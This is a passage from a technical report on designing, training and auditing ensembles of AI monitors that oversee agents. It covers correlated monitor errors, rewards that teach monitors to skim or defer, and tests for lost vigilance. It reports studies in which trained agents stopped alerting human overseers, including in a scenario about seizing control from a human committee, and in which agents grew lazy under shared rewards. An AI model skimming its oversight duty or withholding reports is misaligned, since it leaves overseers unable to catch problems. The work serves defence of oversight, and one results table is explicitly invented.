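Sending a person the cases where two monitors disagree helps only if one of them notices the problem. An ensemble can fail even when every monitor reads carefully and none knows about the others, because they may all make the same mistake. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' test, for example, GPT-4.1 repeated about two thirds of an older classifier's mistakes without seeing the classifier's labels. Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from AI models, but most of them were judging text or answers, not monitoring agents.

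### Measuring shared errors

To find out how far two monitors share errors, a developer can run both on items with known answers and record a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct verdict. The correlation between the two records, φ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the records are identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers make the same error. For monitors that miss a share m₁ and m₂ of real problems, the chance that both miss a given problem is

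m₁m₂ + φ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the share of problems that independent monitors would both miss, and the second is the increase due to correlation. If each monitor misses 20% of problems, 4% get past both when φ is 0, about 10% when φ is 0.39, and 20% when φ is 1.

Correlation removes more of the expected benefit when the monitors are very good. If two monitors each miss 1% of problems independently, they would both miss 0.01%. With φ at 0.39, they both miss about 0.4%, which is still better than one monitor but forty times the rate expected under independence.

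For larger groups, a formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of monitors:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of monitors and φ is the average correlation between pairs. Averaging the monitors' verdicts cancels much of their independent random error, but not the errors they share. The formula gives the number of independent monitors whose average would be equally noisy. Nine judges with φ = 0.391 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. As k grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here.

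### Nine judges that count as two

Those figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 language-inference questions. In two of the sets, the models read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had given it.

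Kohli compared the panel's majority vote with a simulation in which the judges voted independently, each with its actual error rate at each of three levels of difficulty.

| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

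The panel fell 8 to 22 points short of independent voting, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. However, a developer needs labelled answers to find out which judge is best. On MNLI, the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a judge picked at random, which would be right 67.5% of the time on average.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

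Some of these errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the 100 people often disagreed too, but ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation. The effective number rose only to 2.67 on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was 1.99 on RewardBench, a separate test with fixed right answers.

Changing how votes were counted helped little. Kohli tried giving accurate judges more weight and, separately, estimating each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, but the best stable result closed only 11% of the gap to independent voting. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised φ to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 69.2%.

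Adding judges doesn't solve the problem either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models on questions from the same three sources and found an effective number of judges between 1.97 and 2.23. When they compared the panel's answers with the full spread of human opinion instead of a single correct answer, the 32 judges were worth between 2.3 and 6.5 people, so the effective number depends on what counts as an error.

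A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, had an effective number of about 2.6, but together they outperformed every individual judge.

Monitors of AI agents may not closely match these figures, because they read long records in which real problems are rare. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026), the only study here that tested monitors, found that better monitors agree more and that a panel's advantage over its best member shrinks as the members improve. Newer models may not be more independent, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

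### Asking the same model again

If the second check is another call to the same model, it tends to repeat the first one's errors. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked three models to click on a described item in a screenshot. Depending on the model, a second call repeated 64% to 83% of the errors by choosing nearly the same wrong point.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, paired each question with two different sets of documents. A model that got the first version wrong was 3 to 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong as a model that got the first right. Most of the errors therefore came from consistent false beliefs rather than chance.

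Voting can't correct an error that the model makes every time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compared single answers about legal documents with the majority answer from three identical calls. Voting tripled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points across four models.

### Asking a different model

A different model can catch more errors, though part of the benefit may come from the second reviewer being stronger or simply disagreeing more often. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The reviewers included GPT-5.4 and Claude itself, in a new session without the original conversation.

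Two Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors (43%), while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 85 (57%), a statistically significant difference. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 items where every review succeeded, they found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. It found 64 errors on its own in the main comparison, while three separate Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29. The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude, because it relied on keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

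Even the mixed pair tended to miss the same errors. Claude and GPT-5.4 jointly missed 65 of the 150 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been independent. Song's counts give a correlation (φ) of about 0.31 between the two models' misses.

A second reviewer whose findings overlap little with the first's is useful only if it finds real problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker outside model, overlapped less with Claude's findings than GPT-5.4 did, but its reviews scored no better overall than Claude's own.

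Shi and colleagues' results also depend on how many items each alarm sets aside. They compared GPT-6.1's click on a screenshot with a second click and raised an alarm when the two were far apart. The alarm caught 4 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors when the second click came from another call to the same model, and 14 when it came from Gemini 3.8. But the Gemini alarm set aside 14% of all items, and the same-model alarm only 4%. When the researchers adjusted both alarms to set aside about 7%, the Gemini alarm caught 9 errors and the same-model alarm caught 6. Gemini still did better, but by much less, and the error counts are very small.

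Using monitors from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made predictions about shares. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, and their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters. Monitors' errors may be less correlated than this, because share prices are very hard to predict and models that are all optimistic will be wrong together whenever prices fall.

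Lowering the correlation between monitors may catch few extra errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using small classifiers that read the models' activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of the overlap came from each checker's own error rate, so choosing a more accurate model can matter more than choosing an unrelated one.

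A human reviewer may add more variety. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Criticisms from two AI reviewers matched 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people and 5% for an AI and a person. Each AI review was limited to five criticisms, which probably concentrated them on the most obvious problems and may explain part of the difference. The low overlap between AI and human criticisms is still encouraging for mixed ensembles, although reviewers who make different criticisms can still miss the same problems.

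### Giving monitors different evidence

Monitors may also share errors because they all lack the same information. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) changed a number or a name in true statements, then had three small models judge them from memory. When a number was changed, the models' misses had a correlation of 0.40, and all three accepted the same false statement 3 times as often as independent judges would have. When a name was changed, the correlation was 0.37, and all three accepted the same false statement 18 times as often.

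When the same models also received a trusted reference text, they never unanimously accepted a false statement. This is a best case, because the reference always contained the relevant fact. Still, the models hadn't changed, so many of their shared errors must have come from the information they were given.

Zhou and Lin also point out that a system that escalates only disagreements can't catch errors that every judge makes. They propose checking accepted statements against a reference whenever earlier tests show that a panel's judges make many of the same errors. A monitoring system clears too many items to recheck them all, but it could recheck a sample.

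Evidence from outside the panel can help even when the effective number doesn't change. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, added software test results to a panel of AI judges assessing code. In another experiment, the test result replaced one judge's vote only when the majority had won by a single vote, and accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6%. Using the tests alone reached 87.6%, so a developer with a good direct check may not need a panel vote.

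A monitor that looks up what a deleted file contained is more likely to spot a false excuse for deleting it than one that reads only the agent's comments, even if both are copies of the same model.

Monitors can also get different evidence by reading activations instead of text. Gorbett and colleagues found that both members of a pair of activation classifiers accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of models that answered in text. The improvement came from better accuracy, since the classifiers' errors were at least as correlated as the text models' errors (0.28 against 0.25). These figures don't cover a classifier paired with a text model, which might share fewer errors.

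### When extra judges accept more wrong answers

A majority vote amplifies the judges' individual tendencies, whether right or wrong. Suppose each of nine judges independently has a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer. The majority then accepts it only 27% of the time. But if each judge has a 60% chance of accepting it, the majority does so 73% of the time, and adding more judges makes acceptance nearly certain.

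Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, tested eight AI judges and found that majority voting reduced the number of wrong answers accepted on one benchmark but not on another. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single call. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority of nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call did.

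The extra calls on MATH-500 were more wasteful than harmful, because they raised the acceptance of correct answers as well as wrong ones. If a rejection counts as a flag, detection fell from 49.3% to 46.6% and false alarms fell from 6.9% to 4.5%, so the difference between them (J) stayed at about 0.42. The vote had much the same effect as slightly raising the threshold for flagging an answer. When Iyengar used the judges to select a final answer, the extra calls changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

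### Majority votes and single flags

Instead of having monitors vote, a developer can raise an alarm whenever any one of them objects. The usual formula for independent monitors is based on this rule. Correlated errors limit the benefit of extra monitors under both rules, but when one objection is enough, each added monitor can also add false alarms.

The table shows three monitors that each detect 80% of problems and flag 10% of harmless items. The middle row uses the correlation from Kohli's MNLI test for both misses and false alarms. Correlations between pairs don't fully determine how three monitors behave together, so that row also uses the assumption in *Unanimously Bullish* that error rates follow a beta distribution across items.

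| Errors | Any flag: detection | Any flag: false alarms | Any flag: J | Majority: detection | Majority: false alarms | Majority: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99% | 27% | 0.72 | 90% | 3% | 0.87 |
| φ = 0.391 | 93% | 19% | 0.74 | 83% | 8% | 0.74 |
| Identical | 80% | 10% | 0.70 | 80% | 10% | 0.70 |

When errors are independent, the majority rule improves both rates, while the single-flag rule catches nearly everything but raises many false alarms. With φ at 0.391, the majority rule loses most of its advantage, and its detection rate is only three points higher than a single monitor's.

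Under the single-flag rule, correlation slightly increases J because the monitors also raise false alarms on the same items. But the share of missed problems rises from under 1% to almost 7%, so a developer who looks only at J could overlook a serious drop in detection.

The monitors might also miss the same problems but raise false alarms on different items. If misses have a correlation of 0.391 and false alarms are independent, the single-flag rule detects 93% of problems and flags 27% of harmless items. J is then 0.66, compared with 0.70 for one monitor alone.

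Song's figure of 57% for the mixed pair counts an error as found if either reviewer reported it, so it corresponds to the single-flag rule. Roughly 70% of each reviewer's findings matched no planted error. Some of these may have been real defects, but someone would still have to read them all.

A majority vote can also waste a monitor that differs from the others. Suppose two monitors are identical copies and a third is a different model. The copies always agree, so they decide every vote and the third monitor has no effect, however good it is. If the copies detect 80% of problems and the different model independently detects 60%, the single-flag rule detects 92%, while the majority rule still detects 80%. A developer who pays for a different model should therefore let it raise an alarm alone, perhaps with a higher threshold or a more thorough check of its flags to limit false alarms.

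## Training monitors so that each keeps checking

Choosing monitors that miss different problems helps only if each one keeps reading carefully, and training affects whether it does. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the behaviour in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. If a developer trains several monitors together, the score can depend on what the group catches, what each monitor gets right, or both. Some of these ways of scoring would teach a monitor to skim even if it had never done so before.

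The experiments in this section trained AI models, some in teams and some alone, on tasks such as solving problems and answering questions. None of the models were monitors, so the claims below about monitors are based on calculation and inference.

### How a shared reward can teach a monitor to skim

Suppose n monitors check the same transcripts in parallel, and all of them receive one point whenever any of them catches a problem. If monitor i catches a share dᵢ of problems and the monitors miss problems independently, each one's expected reward on a transcript with a problem is

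R = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₙ)

Only the factor (1 − dᵢ) depends on monitor i. If that monitor's detection rate rises by a small amount, R rises by that amount multiplied by all the other factors, ∏(1 − dⱼ) for j ≠ i. This product is the chance that all the other monitors miss the problem. It equals 1 for a monitor working alone. If there are two other monitors that each catch 90% of problems, it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the same improvement raises R by a hundredth as much.

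Developers may also penalize models for long reasoning, because it costs money. Suppose that reading a whole transcript instead of skimming it raises a monitor's detection rate from 60% to 90% but incurs a 0.02-point penalty. On a transcript with a problem, full reading earns a lone monitor an extra 0.3 points on average, far more than the penalty. With the two colleagues, it earns only an extra 0.003, so skimming scores higher. Harmless transcripts favor skimming even more, since full reading incurs the same penalty and catches nothing.

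Training could settle with one monitor reading everything and two skimming, rather than with all three skimming. If two monitors skim, the third gains 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.048 points by reading in full, which is more than the penalty. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, in which one player acts for everyone. Together the three monitors would catch 98.4% of problems, compared with 99.9% if all of them read everything. That is still better than one careful monitor alone, but it misses sixteen times as many problems as three careful monitors would.

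Under this reward, catches minus total length penalties come to 0.964 when one monitor reads and 0.939 when all three do, so monitors that learned to leave the reading to one of them would have learned what the reward favors. The fault is in the reward, which counts a missed problem as no worse than the length penalties for 50 full readings.

If training includes both solo and team episodes, and the prompt states which is which, the same reward teaches a monitor to read when it is alone and skim when other monitors are present. This pattern matches social loafing, but the model need not have learned it from human text. If training includes only team episodes, the monitor may keep skimming when it later works alone.

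Removing the length penalty would remove the incentive to skim, but the incentive to read would still be weak. Detecting a difference of two standard errors between reading and skimming would take about 15 attempts of each kind from a lone monitor and about 2,200 of each kind from a monitor with these two colleagues. Many training methods compare each attempt with a group of attempts at the same task. If a monitor reads in half of its attempts and its colleagues each catch 90% of problems, the team catches the problem in every attempt in about 98% of groups of eight. With a length penalty, rewards within those groups would differ only because of length, so training on them would only teach the monitor to be brief.

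### Lazy agents in teams of language models

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under a shared reward as a recurring failure in published work on training teams of language models. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied two agents that took turns working on a mathematics problem, one planning the solution and the other doing the reasoning. Both agents were the same model with different instructions, and both were rewarded with the score for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often left its turns blank or only summarised what the planner had written.

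The researchers measured this laziness by blocking the model's attention to one agent's turn and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. A small change meant that the blocked turn had contributed little. Both agents contributed substantially before training, but afterward the planner dominated, and accuracy on the MATH500 test had slipped from 75.0% to 74.4%. An instruction to avoid trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

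Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to the training formula, which divided each conversation's weight by its number of turns. Each turn of a successful two-turn conversation therefore counted three times as much as a turn of a successful six-turn one, and early in training the lazy conversations tended to be shorter. Zhang and colleagues also say that short conversations are penalised less when they fail, but dividing by the number of turns penalises them more. The formula therefore explains a preference only for short successes, not for short conversations in general. Still, the case shows that even a weak, unintended pressure towards brevity can make an agent idle.

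The researchers removed the division, added a reward for influencing the next turn, and let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 52.0% to 58.4%. A single agent trained in the usual way scored 55.1%, better than the lazy team but worse than the repaired one. On four of the tests, restoring the division lowered average accuracy by about 5 points, dropping the influence reward lowered it by 6, and dropping the restarts lowered it by 3. Two of those tests have only 30 and 40 questions, so these differences are rough.

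An influence reward would work poorly for monitors. Parallel monitors never read one another's work, so they have no next turn to influence. In a chain, a monitor would earn the reward by swaying the next one, whether or not the first was right. This would encourage the deference that blinded checks are meant to prevent.

However, a shared reward doesn't always make agents idle. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to run small organisations, with one copy acting as chief executive and hiring up to eight others. Every copy received the same credit for the joint result, with no estimate of who had contributed. Average scores on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and the share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. This is compatible with the formula for R, because a dedicated verifier duplicates nobody else's work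 and its catches can still change the result. Three monitors that read the same transcript do duplicate each other's work, so the finding may not apply to them.

Over the same training, the agents reported less often to people outside the organisation. In a simulated cyberattack, an agent alerted the human evaluators in 77% of runs early in training and in none by the end. In a scenario where agents could take control from a human committee, they reported concerns in every run at first and in at most 7% later. In a third scenario, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then recovered. The agents almost always refused to take part in the harm themselves.

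Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because nothing in training rewarded it, but they did not test this or train a comparable single agent. If they are right, training should reward a monitor for catching a problem only when the report reaches someone who can act on it.

### Paying a monitor for the difference it makes

Under counterfactual credit, each monitor's reward is the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that monitor. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls an early version "wonderful life utility" because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed. In a parallel ensemble, the developer can easily calculate this credit by deleting one monitor's verdict and checking whether another monitor caught the problem.

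On a transcript with a problem, the credit is therefore 1 if this monitor alone caught it and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is

dᵢ × ∏(1 − dⱼ), for j ≠ i

A small increase in dᵢ changes this by exactly as much as it changed R. The subtracted part is the colleagues' result, which monitor i can't affect, so subtracting it doesn't change which behaviour scores highest. With two colleagues at 90%, full reading still earns 0.003 points, which is less than the penalty of 0.02.

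Counterfactual credit can reduce noise in training. Under the plain shared reward, a monitor receives a point on almost every attempt, mostly for the other monitors' work. Each point reinforces whatever the monitor did, and the resulting errors cancel out only over many attempts. For the monitor that reads half the time, counterfactual credit lowers the average squared reward, a rough measure of the noise in each training step, from 0.9975 to 0.0075.

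The ordinary method of subtracting the average reward of a group of attempts achieves most of that gain more easily. It brings the figure down to 0.0025, because the team nearly always succeeds. In a parallel ensemble, counterfactual credit is less noisy than this method only for a monitor that misses more than half of the problems.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, tested the idea on pairs of language models. A "Thinker" wrote reasoning that a "Solver" used to answer a mathematics problem. To calculate the Thinker's credit, the researchers had the Solver answer again without the Thinker's message. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so it instead received a mixture of the team's score and its own solo score.

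In the main experiment, the table shows accuracy on MATH500 with each reward.

| Model | Shared reward | Counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 79.4% |

These gains are small for a test of 500 questions, and each comes from a single training run. Other results were mixed. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, Llama improved from 25% to 35% while Qwen2.5 7B fell from 57.5% to 45%. With a different training algorithm, another model's MATH500 score fell from 87.0% to 84.4%.

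Li and colleagues say that counterfactual credit discourages free-riding because a redundant agent no longer gets points for its partner's success. But they prove that, under their assumptions, the expected training signal is the same as with a shared reward. So any benefit must come from less noise or from the further adjustments they made to the scores before training. Their proof guarantees less noise only when the solo result predicts the team's usual score well enough.

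In a chain of monitors, deleting a monitor's verdict is not enough to measure its contribution, because later monitors might have acted differently without that verdict. *COSAC* (2026) handles this by subtracting the team reward expected given the actions an agent has already seen, so the agent receives credit for how its own choice changes what follows. Research on crediting members of a team is still sparse. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods published up to July 2026, Zhang (2026) counted 56 core methods for assigning credit when training language models, and only four were for multiple agents.

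### Paying for each monitor's own verdicts

The simplest way to restore the incentive is to reward each monitor only for its own verdicts. If a monitor gets one point for each problem it flags, reading transcripts in full earns it an extra 0.3 points per transcript that contains a problem, whether it works alone or with fifty others. Individual feedback restored effort in people for a similar reason. To score the verdicts, the developer needs transcripts with known answers, which can come from seeded tests.

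Each monitor should also lose points for flagging harmless transcripts, since otherwise it would score highest by flagging everything. Rewarding visible effort instead, such as the number of files opened, would encourage the monitor to open files without using them.

The weakness of individual rewards is that they give a monitor no extra credit for catching problems the others miss. Suppose 70% of problems are obvious, and two existing monitors each catch 90% of them. The other 30% are subtle, and each monitor catches only 20% of those. A developer wants to add a third monitor that can learn to catch 90% of one kind but none of the other. Its own score is highest if it learns the obvious kind, but the three monitors together would then catch 81% of all problems, compared with 97% if it learned the subtle kind.

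Training on final answers may also make a model's answers less varied. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found this effect in repeated answers from one model, even on questions the model had not solved. That comparison is the relevant one for an ensemble made of copies.

### A combined reward

The developer can encourage monitors to catch different problems by adding a bonus for problems that no other monitor flagged. In a parallel ensemble, this bonus is the same as counterfactual credit. It gives too weak an incentive by itself, but adding it to an individual reward can change which problems a monitor specialises in. In the example above, the third monitor would get more reward by learning to catch the subtle problems if the bonus were more than about 2.2 times the reward for an ordinary catch.

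A bonus for lone catches also gives a monitor a reason to flag doubtful cases. A lone false alarm should therefore cost as much extra as a lone catch earns. This leads to the following reward:

own verdict + w × (team result − team result without this monitor) − length penalty

Each monitor's own verdict scores +1 for flagging a problem, −1 for flagging a harmless transcript and 0 for not flagging. The team result uses the same scores, and a flag from any monitor counts as the team's flag. The weight w sets the size of the bonus.

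The table compares this with other rewards, using w = 3. Half of the transcripts contain a problem, and the two colleagues each detect 90% of problems and flag 10% of harmless transcripts, independently. The third monitor detects 60% of problems if it skims and 90% if it reads fully, and it flags 10% of harmless transcripts either way. Reading fully carries a penalty of 0.02 points. Each figure in the table is the third monitor's expected reward per transcript.

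| Reward | Never flags | Skims | Reads fully | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared team result | **0.40** | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Counterfactual credit only | **0.00** | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.40 |
| Own catches and bonus, false alarms free | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.44 | **0.52** |
| Own verdicts only | 0.00 | 0.25 | **0.38** | 0.00 |
| Combined reward | 0.00 | 0.14 | **0.27** | −1.20 |

Once false alarms count against the team, the third monitor's shared reward is highest if it never flags anything, which is worse than skimming. A monitor that reads fully is the only one to catch 0.9% of the problems, but also the only one to flag 8.1% of the harmless transcripts. Counterfactual credit has the same effect for the same reason. The combined reward is highest for full reading, but only within a limited range of weights. Above about 10, the penalty for lone false alarms outweighs the benefit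 of reading fully, and the reward is again highest for never flagging.

The penalties also have to suit the share of transcripts that contain a problem. If only 1% did, a monitor that never flagged anything would earn more than one that read everything, even under the individual reward. The developer would then have to lower both penalties or train on a set where a larger share of transcripts contain problems.

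Nobody appears to have tested this combined reward on monitors. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) trains teams of language models on a similar reward, which adds a weighted team reward to a separate reward for each agent's role. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) found that even when the team's total reward stayed the same, whether cooperation emerged could depend on which agent received credit for intermediate steps.

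Experiments with older kinds of neural network suggest keeping the team's share of the reward modest. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, compared ensembles of image classifiers trained separately with ensembles trained on their combined prediction. Separate training did better with all eight network designs tested on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly.

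The researchers found that jointly trained networks exaggerate their differences. One shifts its predictions up and another shifts them down, so the members look diverse but their average stays the same. The members also come to depend on each other, and removing a few at random worsens the performance of the rest far more than in a separately trained ensemble. A set of monitors could in principle do something similar, for instance by dividing up the training transcripts according to some meaningless feature.

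Jeffares and colleagues varied the balance between individual and joint training, and the problem typically appeared only when training was almost entirely joint. With three monitors, w = 3 is the halfway point on their scale, which is mildly reassuring. But their experiments averaged image predictions, which is very different from flagging transcripts.

### Training with colleagues present, absent and wrong

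A reward for its own verdicts gives a monitor no new reason to care who else is checking, but it may already have learned to care from human text or earlier training. To remove the habit, a developer could give the monitor the same transcripts in different circumstances:

- alone, with a prompt that says so
- with colleagues announced and present, but their verdicts hidden
- with colleagues announced but in fact absent
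- with a colleague's verdict shown, which is sometimes wrong

If the score depends only on the monitor's own verdict, the announcement doesn't help predict which behaviour will be rewarded, so the monitor can learn to examine every transcript in the same way. Under a shared reward without the absences, varying the announcement would backfire, because it would teach the monitor exactly when it can skim without losing reward.

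Absent colleagues could help even under a shared reward. In the earlier example, full reading is worth 0.3 points if both colleagues are missing and 0.003 if both are there. If they are missing in a share a of the episodes that announce them, reading beats the 0.02 penalty on problem transcripts when

0.3 × [a + 0.01 × (1 − a)] > 0.02

which requires a to be above about 6%. The monitor must have no way to tell which episodes these are. This proposal is also untested, and training would still need many attempts to pick up such a small advantage.

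The closest experiment on mistaken colleagues is in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trained small language models on exam questions with an added claim such as "90% of people choose X". The claim was right half the time, so following it could not improve the score. When the claim was false, the models earned extra points for answering correctly and lost points for following it. When it was true, they earned nothing extra for agreeing but lost points for answering wrongly. On subjects left out of training, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy with misleading cues rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. The model also became less sensitive to irrelevant distractions, which were not in its training.

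Part of this gain came from the model answering more accurately in general. On a smaller set of questions from the training subjects, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 80.8% without any claim and from 63.3% to 68.7% with a false consensus. A false consensus lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points before training and 12 afterwards.

In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained models on quiz questions with or without other agents' answers in the prompt. Models trained with those answers were more accurate when peers were present at test time. Including the answers also made the larger models' accuracy about 4% more stable when peers joined in, but made the smallest models' accuracy less stable by a similar amount. The paper is inconsistent about whether its most accurate method left models more easily swayed than before training. Both experiments showed the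 model its peers' conclusions, so they tested deference. Neither tested the effect of telling a model only that someone else is checking.

Consistency training could teach a monitor to ignore the announcement that others are watching. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, recorded a model's response to a plain prompt, then trained it to respond the same way when the prompt also contained an irrelevant cue, such as the user's preferred answer. This made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to agree with users' wrong suggestions. A developer could record how a monitor examines a transcript, including which files it opens, when told it is the only check, then train it to do the same when the prompt mentions other monitors. The method needs no labelled answers, but it can't make the monitor more diligent than it is alone. Nobody appears to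 have tried it on monitors.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of the method on two small models and found that correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This matters little for an announcement that contains no verdict, since ignoring it loses no information about the transcript. But if the prompt includes another monitor's verdict, the monitor would learn to disregard correct verdicts along with wrong ones.

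The training also worked best when the hint appeared in the same place as in training, before the answer options. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hint to the end of the prompt, two of the four versions of the training removed less than a tenth of the hint's effect. A monitor might learn about other monitors from its instructions, a file header or a message returned by a tool. A developer would need to vary the place and wording of this information during training, then measure diligence with announcements the monitor has never seen.

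## Auditing a monitor ensemble for lost vigilance

However a monitor was trained, the developer still has to find out whether it keeps checking. The developer can do this by running the same seeded test cases under different conditions, but not by reading a log of verdicts. The evidence on how to run such tests comes partly from studies of people, mostly airport screeners, and partly from studies of AI models. Nobody appears to have published results from running the full test described here on an ensemble of AI monitors.

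### One set of cases, three conditions

The developer prepares seeded cases, each containing a known problem, and matching clean cases that contain none. Each monitor examines all of them in three conditions:

- (a) alone, with a prompt that says nobody else is checking
- (b) with a prompt that says others are checking, but without any verdict
- (c) as in (b), but with another monitor's verdict, which is sometimes wrong

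A fall in discrimination (J) from (a) to (b) is lost effort, because only the announcement has changed. A fall from (b) to (c) on cases with a wrong verdict is deference. Errors are correlated if, in (a), pairs of monitors miss the same seeded cases more often than their separate miss rates predict.

The results below are invented. Each cell gives J, followed by the detection and false-alarm rates.

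| Monitor | (a) Alone | (b) Told that others check | (c) Shown a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 (80%, 10%) | 0.50 (60%, 10%) | 0.46 (58%, 12%) |
| B | 0.70 (80%, 10%) | 0.69 (79%, 10%) | 0.10 (45%, 35%) |
| C | 0.70 (80%, 10%) | 0.70 (80%, 10%) | 0.65 (77%, 12%) |

Monitor A checks less when other monitors are present, and B follows the verdicts it sees. C appears to have neither problem. But suppose that B and C, each working alone, both miss the same 15% of seeded cases. If their errors were independent, their individual miss rates would imply that both miss only 4%. C therefore adds little to B, however carefully it reads.

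A wrong verdict is "no problem" on a seeded case and "problem" on a clean one, so deferring to wrong verdicts lowers detection and raises false alarms. The developer should choose at random which cases get a wrong verdict, because in ordinary use earlier monitors probably go wrong mostly on hard cases, where the next monitor would struggle anyway. The cases with a correct verdict are also worth scoring, because they show what would be lost by hiding verdicts.

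An AI monitor that starts each case in a fresh session can receive wrong verdicts half the time without learning to distrust them. Because people do learn to distrust them, a test of human reviewers has to keep wrong verdicts rare and will take longer. Bertović's inspectors, for example, gave more weight to a colleague's visible mistakes than to the colleague's reputation.

A monitor told about other monitors might also read just as closely but require stronger evidence before flagging a case. To check, the developer can ask the monitor for a suspicion score on every case, then compare detection in (a) and (b) at thresholds that give the same false-alarm rate. If the difference in detection disappears, the monitor has only raised its threshold for flagging.

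### How many cases and how many wordings

Suppose a monitor detects 40% of problems alone and 30% when told that others are checking. The number of seeded cases needed in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of noticing a real difference (80% power). For 40% and 30%, this comes to 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 cases per condition. Detecting the same fall in J takes more, because false alarms add noise of their own. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, each condition needs about 500 seeded and 500 clean cases.

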